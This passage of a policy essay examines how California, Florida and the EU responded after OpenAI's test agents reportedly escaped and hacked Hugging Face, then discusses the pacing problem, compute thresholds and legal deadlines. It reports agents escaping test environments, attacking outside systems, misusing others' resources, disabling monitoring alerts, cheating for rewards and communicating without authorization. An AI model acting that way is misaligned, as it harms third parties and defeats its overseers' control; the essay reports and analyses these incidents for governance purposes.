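Others read the Act more broadly. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that a model may fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but that developers may not have to report future incidents. Stanciuc writes that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the breaches could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

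The wording of the Act gives this broader reading some support. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use, which suggests that what happens before the sale counts. But the article applies only to providers of models that meet the definition, so the outcome may depend on whether the experimental models were new or were later versions of models that OpenAI already sold.

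According to California, OpenAI deliberately removes or omits safeguards while it trains and experiments with its models, then adds them to the versions it releases. Under the narrow reading, the Act would therefore not apply when the models have the fewest safeguards.

### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. According to Huxiu, OpenAI staff had noticed unusual communications during testing in May but let the training continue. California alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed evidence that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

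The victim found the attack before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI had the logs and the engineers. This weakens the argument that companies should enforce their own duties because they know their models best. One reason for the failure may be that developers leave much of the monitoring to AI systems. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR told Congress many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on instructions in the prompt to restrain them. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

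Regulators did no better, since none of them could see into OpenAI's test environment. The EU learned of the attack from a company blog post. An embedded evaluator might have pressed OpenAI about the warning signs in May, but the company did not announce its first agreements with such evaluators until November.

Hugging Face is also much better equipped than most victims to spot an AI agent on its servers. According to the nonprofits' complaint, agents tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico, and a library has far less of that expertise. Nobody knows how many other breaches went unnoticed.

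### Who judged it

OpenAI was the first to assess its own conduct, in a report published on August 26. The report describes four kinds of misbehavior by the company's models, including cheating to earn rewards, excessive persistence and unauthorized communication. Huxiu says OpenAI treated the episode as a warning shot, and criticizes the company for avoiding the question of its safety culture.

By September 6, Bonta had opened a formal investigation. His office served a subpoena around the end of the month, which it announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The office says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. California sued on November 16, less than seven weeks after the September subpoena.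 It appears to have been the first state to sue over the Hugging Face attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which cites the BBC.

OpenAI says that since the attack it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned behavior. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He said the company had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

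Pusateri's objection that the suit singles out OpenAI has some merit, since Huxiu reports that Claude and Meta's Muse Spark also got into outside systems during tests. But much of California's case concerns OpenAI's own conduct, such as what it promised the public about secure testing and whether it ignored warnings, and other companies' accidents are not a defense to those allegations. A court has yet to decide whether the allegations are true, and the state's account of the subpoenas is also only one side of a dispute.

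The European Commission has moved more slowly. Its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The office's first requests to developers covered outside evaluation and monitoring, as well as security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Accounts differ on when it asked about the breaches. Huxiu links the office's August requests to them, while Stanciuc dates the requests about the breaches to October. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any EU organizations.

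Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said officials were still assessing the two companies' replies.

| Date in 2026 | Days after disclosure | OpenAI | States and the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | | Staff notice unusual communications, and training continues | |
| July 21 | 0 | Discloses the attack | |
| August 2 | 12 | | The Commission's enforcement powers take effect |
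| August 24 | 34 | | The AI Office sends developers its first formal requests |
| August 26 | 36 | Publishes its report on the attack | |
| By September 6 | At most 47 | | California opens a formal investigation |
| September 28 | 69 | | Florida asks a court to halt development |
| About September 30 | About 71 | | California serves a subpoena |
| November 16 | 118 | | California sues |
| December 6 | 138 | | The Commission is still assessing replies |

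Counting from the day of the disclosure, the company acted faster than California. By the end of August, it had paused some training, announced more monitoring and published its report. California took almost four months to sue, about twice as long as OpenAI took to move from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra.

But the comparison makes OpenAI look faster than it was, because it leaves out the time before the disclosure. If staff saw the first signs in May, OpenAI took at least seven weeks to tell the public about the attack. California opened its investigation within seven weeks of the disclosure. OpenAI acted quickly once the attack was public, but much more slowly on warnings that only its staff could see.

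The comparison is also a little unfair to the states and the EU. The Commission's powers were not yet in force when the attack happened, New York's law does not take effect until January 2027, and California had to build its case on laws written for other purposes. A regulator with a few years' practice and a clear right to inspect test environments might be much faster.

### Penalties and repairs

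OpenAI did most of the repair work, by pausing some training for two weeks and expanding its monitoring.

These measures probably cost far more than any fine under SB 53. For the developer with $50 billion in revenue in the earlier example, delaying a new model by two weeks costs about $200 million, or 200 times the maximum fine for one violation. So the fines cannot explain why OpenAI acted. It may have feared larger lawsuits or the loss of customers, or its executives may have been alarmed. Its agents had also attacked its own systems, so it had a selfish reason to fix the problem. We cannot separate these motives with only one case, so we cannot tell how OpenAI would have behaved if no state had been watching, or how it would treat a danger that threatened only people outside the company.

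The states have not yet imposed a penalty for the breaches. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counts each of the 80 losses of control, the maximum is $200,000. If it counts each customer who received a misleading assurance, the maximum for a million customers would be $2.5 billion. Any penalty would be in addition to the profits that California wants OpenAI to give up.

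Florida has asked for the most drastic remedy. On September 28, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it has independent safety guardrails. He filed the motion in a lawsuit he had brought on June 1, before the attack on Hugging Face. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes that lawsuit, which accused the company of deceptive practices, negligence and creating a public nuisance. The motion adds the breaches as evidence and also asks the court to make OpenAI keep minors off ChatGPT and stop misrepresenting how safe it is.

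The motion also uses OpenAI's own statements in favor of slowing down, arguing that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". Uthmeier said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, could join the request if he meant what he had said. Altman could reply that he wanted everyone to slow down together. An order against OpenAI alone would leave its competitors free to continue, the problem that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause.

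But a court order would last longer, because OpenAI would need a court's permission to stop obeying an injunction, whereas it can end its extra monitoring whenever it likes. The European Commission would find it harder to force a repair even if the AI Act applies, because the Commission's power to withdraw a model from the market does little about a model that isn't on the market yet. It would have to order OpenAI to reduce the risk, or fine the company.

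The nonprofits are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to halt further development by all five, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). This avoids the problem of stopping only one competitor. Their lawsuit relies on the same Unfair Competition Law as California's, but unlike the Attorney General, private plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property because of the practices they challenge.

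## Whether technology outruns the law

California sued OpenAI under general laws much older than the technology, including public nuisance provisions from 1872. SB 53, which legislators wrote for frontier AI in 2025, fits the breaches of 2026 less well. A law's age is therefore a poor guide to whether it still works. Yet people who want to leave safety rules to companies often argue that AI will have changed by the time a legislature acts.

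### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, uses the term "pacing problem" to describe technology moving faster than the institutions that govern it (ASU News, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he argued that technology was accelerating while the law, if anything, was slowing down, with legislatures in gridlock and courts moving very slowly. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others under no meaningful oversight.

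David Collingridge described a different problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a government can still steer it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is difficult and expensive.

Faster lawmaking helps with the pacing problem but not with Collingridge's dilemma, because even a legislature that could pass a law overnight would not know what to write. The dilemma calls for ways to learn sooner, such as compulsory reports and tests, and for keeping later changes possible. For instance, once a developer has let anyone download a model's weights, it cannot get them back, however quickly legislators act.

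The gap in SB 53 looks more like Collingridge's dilemma. California's legislators worked quickly, but they did not foresee that agents would break out of a test and hack other companies without injuring anyone.

### The argument from speed

The case for leaving the rules to companies goes like this:

1. AI changes substantially within months.
2. Laws take years to make and to change.
3. An outdated rule is useless or harmful.
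4. So the companies, which can revise their rules at any time, should write and enforce them.

Simple arithmetic seems to strongly support the first two premises. The EU's AI Act took 40 months to go from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. A capability that doubles every six months would grow about a hundredfold in that time (2^(40/6)).

Six months is only an assumption. The best-known measurements come from METR, which estimates a model's "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers time human experts on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then run a model several times on each task. They plot the model's success rate against the human time. The time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which they expect the model to succeed half the time. A model with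 a two-hour horizon usually works much faster than a person, and it can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about 2,200-fold in 40 months. It would grow about tenfold in the roughly one year that SB 53 took to go from being introduced as a bill to being in force.

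The table shows the same calculation for other estimates. The earlier figures for software tasks come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and those for hacking come from Britain's AI Security Institute.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Growth in 40 months (AI Act) | Growth in 12 months (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assumed capability | 6 months | 100-fold | 4-fold |
| Length of software tasks, trend since 2019 | 196 days | 74-fold | 3.6-fold |
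| The same, trend since 2023 | 131 days | 630-fold | 7-fold |
| The same, trend since 2024 | 89 days | 13,000-fold | 17-fold |
| The same, November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 2,200-fold | 10-fold |
| Length of hacking tasks, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 32-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Length of hacking tasks, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 360-fold | 6-fold |

Small differences in the doubling time lead to large differences in growth over 40 months. A pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that METR's doubling times change by less than 10% under different assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. But changing the 3.6-month doubling time by even 10% in either direction would put growth over 40 months between about 1,100-fold and 5,200-fold.

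It is also unclear what a 2,200-fold increase means. It refers to the length of tasks, and a model that can do tasks 2,200 times as long is not 2,200 times as capable or as dangerous. The gain that a given multiple represents depends on the starting length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of METR's data, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

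Horizons on real work are much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Faisal reports that, at an 80% success rate, Naam puts the real horizon at about 16 minutes in OpenAI and nine in Google, while the extrapolations are 33 and 41 times longer. Unlike office work, METR's tasks are mostly tidy and have a checkable answer. But hacking is closer to METR's tasks than to office work, because a break-in either succeeds or fails. Hacking has also progressed faster than the institute's estimate of 4.7 months, since Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did significantly better than that trend.

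The first premise therefore holds for at least some dangerous abilities. Whether the second holds depends on the legislature. California needed about a year. The EU's rules on frontier models were less than 40 months old when they took effect, because the Commission's original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models and legislators added them during the negotiations.

But technology keeps changing after a law passes. California finished the text of SB 53 in September 2025. If METR's horizon kept doubling at the latest rate, it would be about 17 times as long by December 2026. How easily a legislature or an agency can amend a rule may matter more than how long the rule took to write.

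### Which parts of a rule age

Usually only part of a rule goes out of date, not the whole rule at once, as the third premise assumes. In 1990 the US Congress set increasingly strict requirements for areas that missed the national ozone standard, and tied them to the standard then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour. The same law required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the limit and the way it measured ozone. The law's aim of cleaner air was still current, but the requirements tied to the old standard no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed.

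In AI, a test can go out of date within months. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks in its suite that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By May it was warning that the suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. If a statute had made the January suite compulsory, developers would soon have been running a test that could no longer reliably measure the best models, whereas METR could add longer tasks to its own suite.

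A duty to assess and report risk doesn't specify a technique, so it becomes outdated much more slowly than one that does. Anthropic's quick tests for biological weapons stopped being informative once its models knew enough biology to pass most of them. A company legally required to run those tests could comply by continuing to run them, but a company required to assess the risk would have to look for a better test. Whistleblower protection, record-keeping and SB 53's definition of a catastrophe by the number of casualties or the cost of the damage depend even less on how AI works, though inflation will slowly lower the real value of the definition's $1 billion threshold.

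Reporting deadlines are somewhere in between. Fifteen days may be reasonable for reporting a fraud committed by people, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face finished in two and a half days.

### How a compute threshold ages

Whether the laws cover a model depends on how much compute is used to train it. The threshold is 10^25 operations in Europe and 10^26 in California and New York. Legislators use training compute because a developer can estimate it before training a model and count it afterward, while nobody can measure how dangerous a model will be before it exists. But compute is only a proxy for capability, and the thresholds become outdated as the relation between the two changes.

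Developers keep finding ways to train models with less compute. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today is above both California's threshold and Europe's. In a year, another developer could build an equally capable model with 6.7 × 10^25 operations, which is below California's threshold. In three years, it would take 7.4 × 10^24, which is below Europe's too. At this rate, a threshold ten times lower, like Europe's, lasts about two years longer.

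Legislators could adjust the compute threshold regularly, but the right direction depends on which models the law is meant to cover. If it is meant to cover every model that could help make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall by two-thirds each year as such models need less compute to train. If it is meant to cover only the most advanced models, and the leading developers triple their compute each year, the threshold should triple too. Starting from the same level, the second threshold would be 81 times the first after two years. Legislators have to choose between these aims before anyone can say that a threshold is out of date.

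The other weakness is that a model can become more capable after its main training run. SB 53 counts the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning, but not the compute the model uses when it works on a problem. Developers can improve the same model's results by giving it better tools or letting it reason for longer. The AI Security Institute has warned that low-budget tests understate hacking ability, because a model may succeed at some tasks only with a larger budget. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, a technique called distillation, and get much of the large model's ability with far less compute.

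None of this is likely to exempt the leading developers from the laws soon, because they keep using more compute for each generation of models. The thresholds are more likely to miss companies a year or two behind them, whose models may by then be as dangerous as the ones that first worried legislators. The European Commission can at least change its threshold without new legislation, and can designate models below it. Anthropic still included a compute threshold in its June 2026 proposal for mandatory testing, presumably because nobody has found another measure as easy to check in advance.

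### Rules and principles

A legislature worried that its laws will become outdated can write less specific duties. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum from rules, such as a requirement to evaluate models using a set protocol, to principles, such as a requirement that AI systems be safe and secure. Rules specify exactly what developers must do and are easier to enforce, but they can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, but they leave developers unsure what is required and cost more to enforce.

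Replacing a specific rule with a general standard can weaken enforcement, as the earlier example of a developer with $50 billion in revenue shows. Skipping a three-week test gains the developer about $300 million. If a rule plainly requires the test, and officials detect the breach half the time and always win, the expected European fine is $750 million. If the law requires only adequate precautions, and a court agrees with the officials in two cases out of five, the expected fine falls to $300 million and the developer breaks even. The state would then need better detection or a larger fine to deter the developer as strongly as before.

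Uncertainty also burdens careful developers. A company that tests for two weeks cannot know whether a court will later decide that it should have tested for three. It might test for an unnecessary third week to be safe, or pay lawyers to argue that two were enough. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can handle this uncertainty, which is plausible for companies with billions in revenue but less so for a small one that crosses a compute threshold.

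They recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely oversee how companies apply them, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. The law should then probably become more specific as people learn which practices work. They assume that regulators are better at judging a company's safety practices than at writing detailed rules for them, and that companies' incentives differ from the public interest.

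This seems right, but a principle needs a capable overseer. Without one, the company decides what the principle means, which is close to company enforcement. The federal testing center is small and cannot enforce anything, so the United States does not yet have the capacity this approach requires. Until it does, fairly simple rules may work better even if they go out of date sooner, because officials with little expertise can still check whether a company followed them.

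### Does speed favor companies?

Even if all three premises were true, it would not follow that companies should enforce their own duties. The speed of technological change is a reason to give someone the discretion to act without waiting for a new law, but a regulator could have that discretion. The Federal Aviation Administration needed no new statute to ground the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second crash. In June 2026 the US government used existing export controls to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models.

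Companies can revise rules faster than legislatures can, but Anthropic used that flexibility to drop its promise to pause. The argument from speed, like the broader case for company enforcement, works only if companies use their freedom to reduce risk, and the pace of AI is no reason to believe they will.

Companies also have trouble keeping up. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack from the victim, and Anthropic's long laboratory trial on biological risk gave ambiguous results. Part of the problem is that AI advances faster than the science of measuring its dangers, and letting companies set the rules does not speed up that science.

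A regulator's speed depends on what kind of power it has. American agencies often take years to change a general rule, because they have to publish proposals, consider comments and prepare for lawsuits. An agency that can order a particular developer to test or withdraw a particular model can act much sooner, but broader powers to act quickly also give it more opportunities to make mistakes. Courts may still slow it down. In the Microsoft antitrust case in 2001, federal judges were ruling on conduct from six years earlier, in a market that had changed since.

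### Acting late and acting early

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares politics to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. He writes that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years it can take Congress to act. He worries that even recent moves toward regulation are at least a year behind the technology. If METR's horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year.

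The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* argues that some of the law's delay is sensible. Regulators need time to understand a new technology, their work may be wasted if it fails to catch on, and premature rules can regulate too much or too little. AI has caught on, so there is now little reason to worry about wasted work, but badly framed rules are still a risk.

A mistake in a law can also be hard to undo. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, at a time when experts thought such substances were rare. Scientists soon found that perhaps half of all chemicals cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Federal agencies tried to exempt trivial risks, but the ban was absolute, and courts repeatedly ruled that only Congress could change it. Congress did so in 1996, 38 years after passing it.

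Amodei accepts much of this argument for 2023 and 2024. He says it was unclear then what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so detailed laws might have imposed pointless work while missing the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety practices and report incidents, and hoped the evidence would help make later laws more precise. This is a sensible answer to Collingridge's dilemma, because it gathers knowledge while the technology is still fairly easy to control. Amodei now considers the risks clear enough for binding rules.

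His advice for the next stage is harder to reconcile with his complaint about speed. He wants lawmakers to design policies for the dangers emerging today without getting ahead of themselves, while preparing to respond faster to new ones. If Congress took three years to pass such a law, METR's horizon would have grown about a thousandfold at the latest rate, and today's dangers might no longer be the ones that mattered. To prepare for faster responses, lawmakers would then have to set up the agency, with its staff and powers, before anyone knows exactly what they will be for, and leave the tests and thresholds for later.

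## Fixed legal deadlines

A legislature that leaves tests and thresholds for later still has to say when companies and officials must act. AI laws contain four kinds of date, and fast technical change is a much bigger problem for some than for others.

| Kind of deadline | Example | Effect of fast technical change |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a duty | New York's RAISE Act applies from January 1, 2027 | Small, unless the duty names a technique that may be obsolete by then |
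| Date for an agency to issue rules or standards | California has until January 1, 2029 to set up its register of AI auditors | Models improve while the agency works, and a detailed standard may be outdated when it appears |
| Recurring report | Large developers review their frameworks every year under SB 53 | Each interval covers more change than the last |
| Time allowed after an incident | Developers have 15 days to report most incidents in California | The harm may be over before the report is due |

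The effect of a fixed deadline is easiest to quantify for recurring reports. At the latest rate, METR's time horizon grows tenfold between annual reviews, compared with 3.6-fold on the trend since 2019. Developers would now need a review about every seven months to keep growth between reviews to 3.6-fold. Legislators can easily shorten the interval, but Anthropic found that assessing its models every three months made its teams rush.

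Start dates have a different weakness, because legislators often set them on the assumption that an agency or a standards body will have finished its own work in time. The European Union made that assumption about its rules for high-risk AI, and it was wrong. Improvements in models are not the problem, since the duty to publish a safety framework will make as much sense in 2027 as it did when New York passed its law.

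### Europe's late standards

High-risk systems under the AI Act include tools that employers use to sort job applicants, banks use to judge borrowers and police use to identify people. Most are not frontier models. Their providers must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the requirements on these stand-alone systems, and August 2, 2027 for those on AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts.

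The requirements are general, and European standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical detail. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. Without such a standard, the company has to decide what counts as adequate human oversight of a hiring tool, for example, and the regulator may disagree.

The dates of the standards in the next table come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date. The dates of the legislation come mainly from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which changed the deadlines.

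| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks for standards by April 2025 |
| April 2025 | The standards bodies miss the deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss an extended deadline |
| November 19, 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk rules |
| March 13, 2026 | The Council, which represents the member states, adopts its position |
| March 26, 2026 | Parliament adopts its position |
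| June 16, 2026 | Parliament approves the final text |
| June 29, 2026 | The Council approves it |
| July 27, 2026 | The Omnibus takes effect |
| August 2, 2026 | Original start date for stand-alone systems |
| October 2026 | The first of the standards appears, on quality management |
| December 2, 2027 | New start date for stand-alone systems |
| August 2, 2028 | New start date for systems in products |

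The stand-alone systems therefore got 16 more months, and those in products got 12. In the preamble to the Omnibus, legislators blamed the delay on late standards and guidance, and on member states that had been slow to set up national authorities. They wrote that keeping the original date could significantly raise compliance costs.

The European Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses €68 million to €204 million, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for Members of the European Parliament. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, which could have compared that saving with the harm the rules might have prevented in the meantime. It argued in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) that the amendments were technical and left no real policy options to compare.

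### Why legislators chose dates

The Commission first proposed tying the start of the rules to the readiness of the standards. It would have issued a decision once it was satisfied that companies had adequate standards, specifications or guidelines. Stand-alone systems would have had to comply six months after that decision, and systems in products twelve months after. If the Commission never issued a decision, the rules would have started on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems in products.

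Business groups disagreed about whether the rules should start on fixed dates or depend on when the standards were ready. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the start tied to the standards because its members rely on them. The telecommunications industry wanted a full year after the standards were in place. But CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for fixed dates. The German AI Association (2026) complained that under the Commission's mechanism "companies cannot plan". Nobody knew when the Commission's decision would come, and the CADE Project's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* pointed out that it could come early, leaving companies six months to comply.

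The Council and Parliament both rejected the mechanism. Members of Parliament wanted "predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and adopted their position by 569 votes to 45.

The dates they chose were the latest ones in the Commission's proposal, so companies got both certainty and the longest delay on offer. The fixed dates may not have delayed the rules by much. In late 2025, the committee drafting the standards indicated that the full set might not be available before December 2026, according to MoFo's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. If the Commission had declared the standards ready that month, the rules for stand-alone systems would have started in June 2027, six months before the fixed date. But by October the standards bodies had published only one standard, so the Commission would probably have issued its decision later,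 if at all.

### The dates that held

The National Law Review warned organizations not to mistake the Omnibus for a broad pause. The ban on practices such as social scoring has applied since February 2025, and most of the rest of the Act began to apply on August 2, 2026, as planned.

The duties of frontier developers also started on time, in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers had no official standards to follow either, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write standards for general-purpose models. Instead, it had organized the code of practice, which came out on July 10, 2025, about two months late but three weeks before the duties began.

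Two sets of duties in the same law faced the same shortage of standards, but only the high-risk rules were delayed. The other duties kept their date because the code was a good enough substitute for standards, though an imperfect one. The code was easier to write because it had to suit only a handful of large developers, while the high-risk rules cover thousands of companies in many industries. It also carries less legal weight, since following it does not create a presumption of compliance.

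The Omnibus made two smaller changes to the timetable. Companies whose systems were already on the market got four more months, until December 2, 2026, to mark AI-generated content in a way that machines can detect. National authorities got until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI under supervision.

### Bought time or weaker protection

Critics attacked the delay from opposite sides. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, wanted legislators to change the rules themselves. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that the EU had only given itself more time. Postponing the requirements until December 2027 does not fix any flaws in their design.

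Consumer and rights groups think the delay leaves people with less protection. The European consumer organization BEUC objected to the later dates. Niestadt reports that Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, and its partner LobbyControl called the Omnibus "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". Their criticism also covered other parts of the Omnibus, including wider permission to process sensitive personal data. Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, writes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that large technology companies had lobbied for more time.

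The legislators in charge described the delay differently. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, told Parliament that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Her Irish colleague Michael McNamara said the aim was legal certainty while preserving the Act's structure. Both statements come from *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the final vote, in which 423 members voted in favor, 57 voted against and 174 abstained.

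Some of the protection lost to the delay may never return. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, this exemption covers a whole model, so a provider that has lawfully sold one unit can keep selling identical ones without meeting the new requirements. For example, a hiring tool launched in January 2027 would have had to comply from its first day under the original deadline, but the new one lets the company sell it for years without complying, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The delay gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027 and to put off major redesigns afterward.

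This problem may be smaller for fast-changing software, since a company that stops improving its product for years will probably lose customers. The exemption is worth more to makers of products that change slowly, such as lifts.

### Fast technology or slow institutions

The reasons legislators gave for the delay were almost all institutional. The standards bodies missed two deadlines, guidance came late, and member states were slow to set up authorities. Generative AI may have made the standards harder to write, but member states could appoint national regulators without any new scientific discovery.

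The same legislators responded quickly to a new technology in another part of the Omnibus. The Commission's proposal in November 2025 contained no ban on "nudifier" apps, which use AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The Council added one in March 2026, and it became law in July and has applied since December 2. That took less than nine months, while the first of the standards took more than three years. A ban is much simpler than a technical standard, but the standards bodies were late with rules on long-familiar subjects such as documentation and quality management.

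The incentives were also uneven. A company can be fined for breaking the high-risk rules, but when a standards body missed its deadline, the deadline was extended. The Omnibus sets further deadlines for the Commission, including August 1, 2027 for guidelines on AI in regulated products and September 2, 2027 for guidance on monitoring systems after sale. The second is only three months before the rules for stand-alone systems begin. Legislators asked the Commission to have support ready in time "to avoid further delays", but the preamble mentions no penalty if it fails to do so.

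### Colorado's law that never started

Colorado has postponed its AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. The act required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems did not discriminate in important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. It was originally due to take effect on February 1, 2026. Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before then.

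Colorado legislators could not agree on how to change the state's AI law, so in a special session in August 2025 they delayed its effective date to June 30, 2026. In May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued, the state replaced the law. The replacement, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, drops the general duty of care and relies more on telling people when an automated system has influenced a decision about them.

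By then, more than two and a half years will have passed since Polis signed the original law, and none of its main duties will ever have applied. Businesses opposed the duties, and each approaching start date gave them and the legislators a reason to bargain. Legislators only postponed the duties before the first date, then passed a weaker law before the second. Technical change had little to do with either decision.

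### Missed deadlines elsewhere

US federal agencies have long missed many of the deadlines that Congress sets for them. A 1985 study by two environmental institutes found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had met only 14% of its congressional deadlines. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to write hundreds of rules. By the law firm Davis Polk's count, 279 of the deadlines for these rules had passed by July 2013, and the agencies had missed about three-fifths of them.

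A deadline may speed up rulemaking even if the agency misses it. Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell's *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008) examined two decades of federal rulemaking and found that agencies finished rules with a statutory deadline only modestly sooner than other rules. Agencies working to a deadline were also more likely to skip the usual period for public comment. That would be a loss for AI rules, because comments from outside the industry are one of the main protections against regulatory capture. A deadline can also draw staff away from more important work that has no deadline. Its main advantage may be legal, because it is much easier to sue an agency for missing a clear date than for being slow.

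**Cars.** The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by the same amount by 1976. No carmaker had the technology to do this, but Congress chose the targets to protect public health and expected the deadlines to force companies to invent it. In 1973 the EPA granted a one-year extension but set weaker interim limits for 1975. Congress and the agency then postponed the full targets several more times.

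| Pollutant (grams per mile) | Level before the law | Interim limit for 1975 | Full target | Original date | When the target took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 4.1 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 34 | 15 | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for some models |
| Nitrogen oxides | 4.0 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 1976 | From 1994 |

The carmakers missed the 1975 date, but the interim limits for that year were still 63% below pre-law levels for hydrocarbons and 56% below for carbon monoxide. To meet them, manufacturers fitted catalytic converters to most new American cars. Lead ruins a converter, so gas stations also had to sell unleaded fuel, which helped reduce lead pollution. In a 2005 study, David Gerard and Lester Lave stressed that companies invested because the threat of enforcement was credible. Without the interim limits, the extension would have let carmakers put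 off the converter.

**Trains.** In September 2008 a commuter train in Los Angeles ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within weeks, Congress gave railroads until the end of 2015 to install positive train control, which brakes a train automatically if the driver fails to. As the deadline approached, most railroads were far from ready. They warned that they would have to stop carrying passengers and some chemicals, and Congress extended the deadline by three years, with up to two more for railroads that qualified.

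At the end of 2016, a year after the original deadline, the system was working on only about 16% of the freight route miles that needed it. In December 2017, an Amtrak train in Washington State took a curve much too fast and derailed, killing three people. Federal investigators concluded that the system would have prevented the crash. By the end of 2020, railroads were running the system on all of the nearly 58,000 route miles that the law covered.

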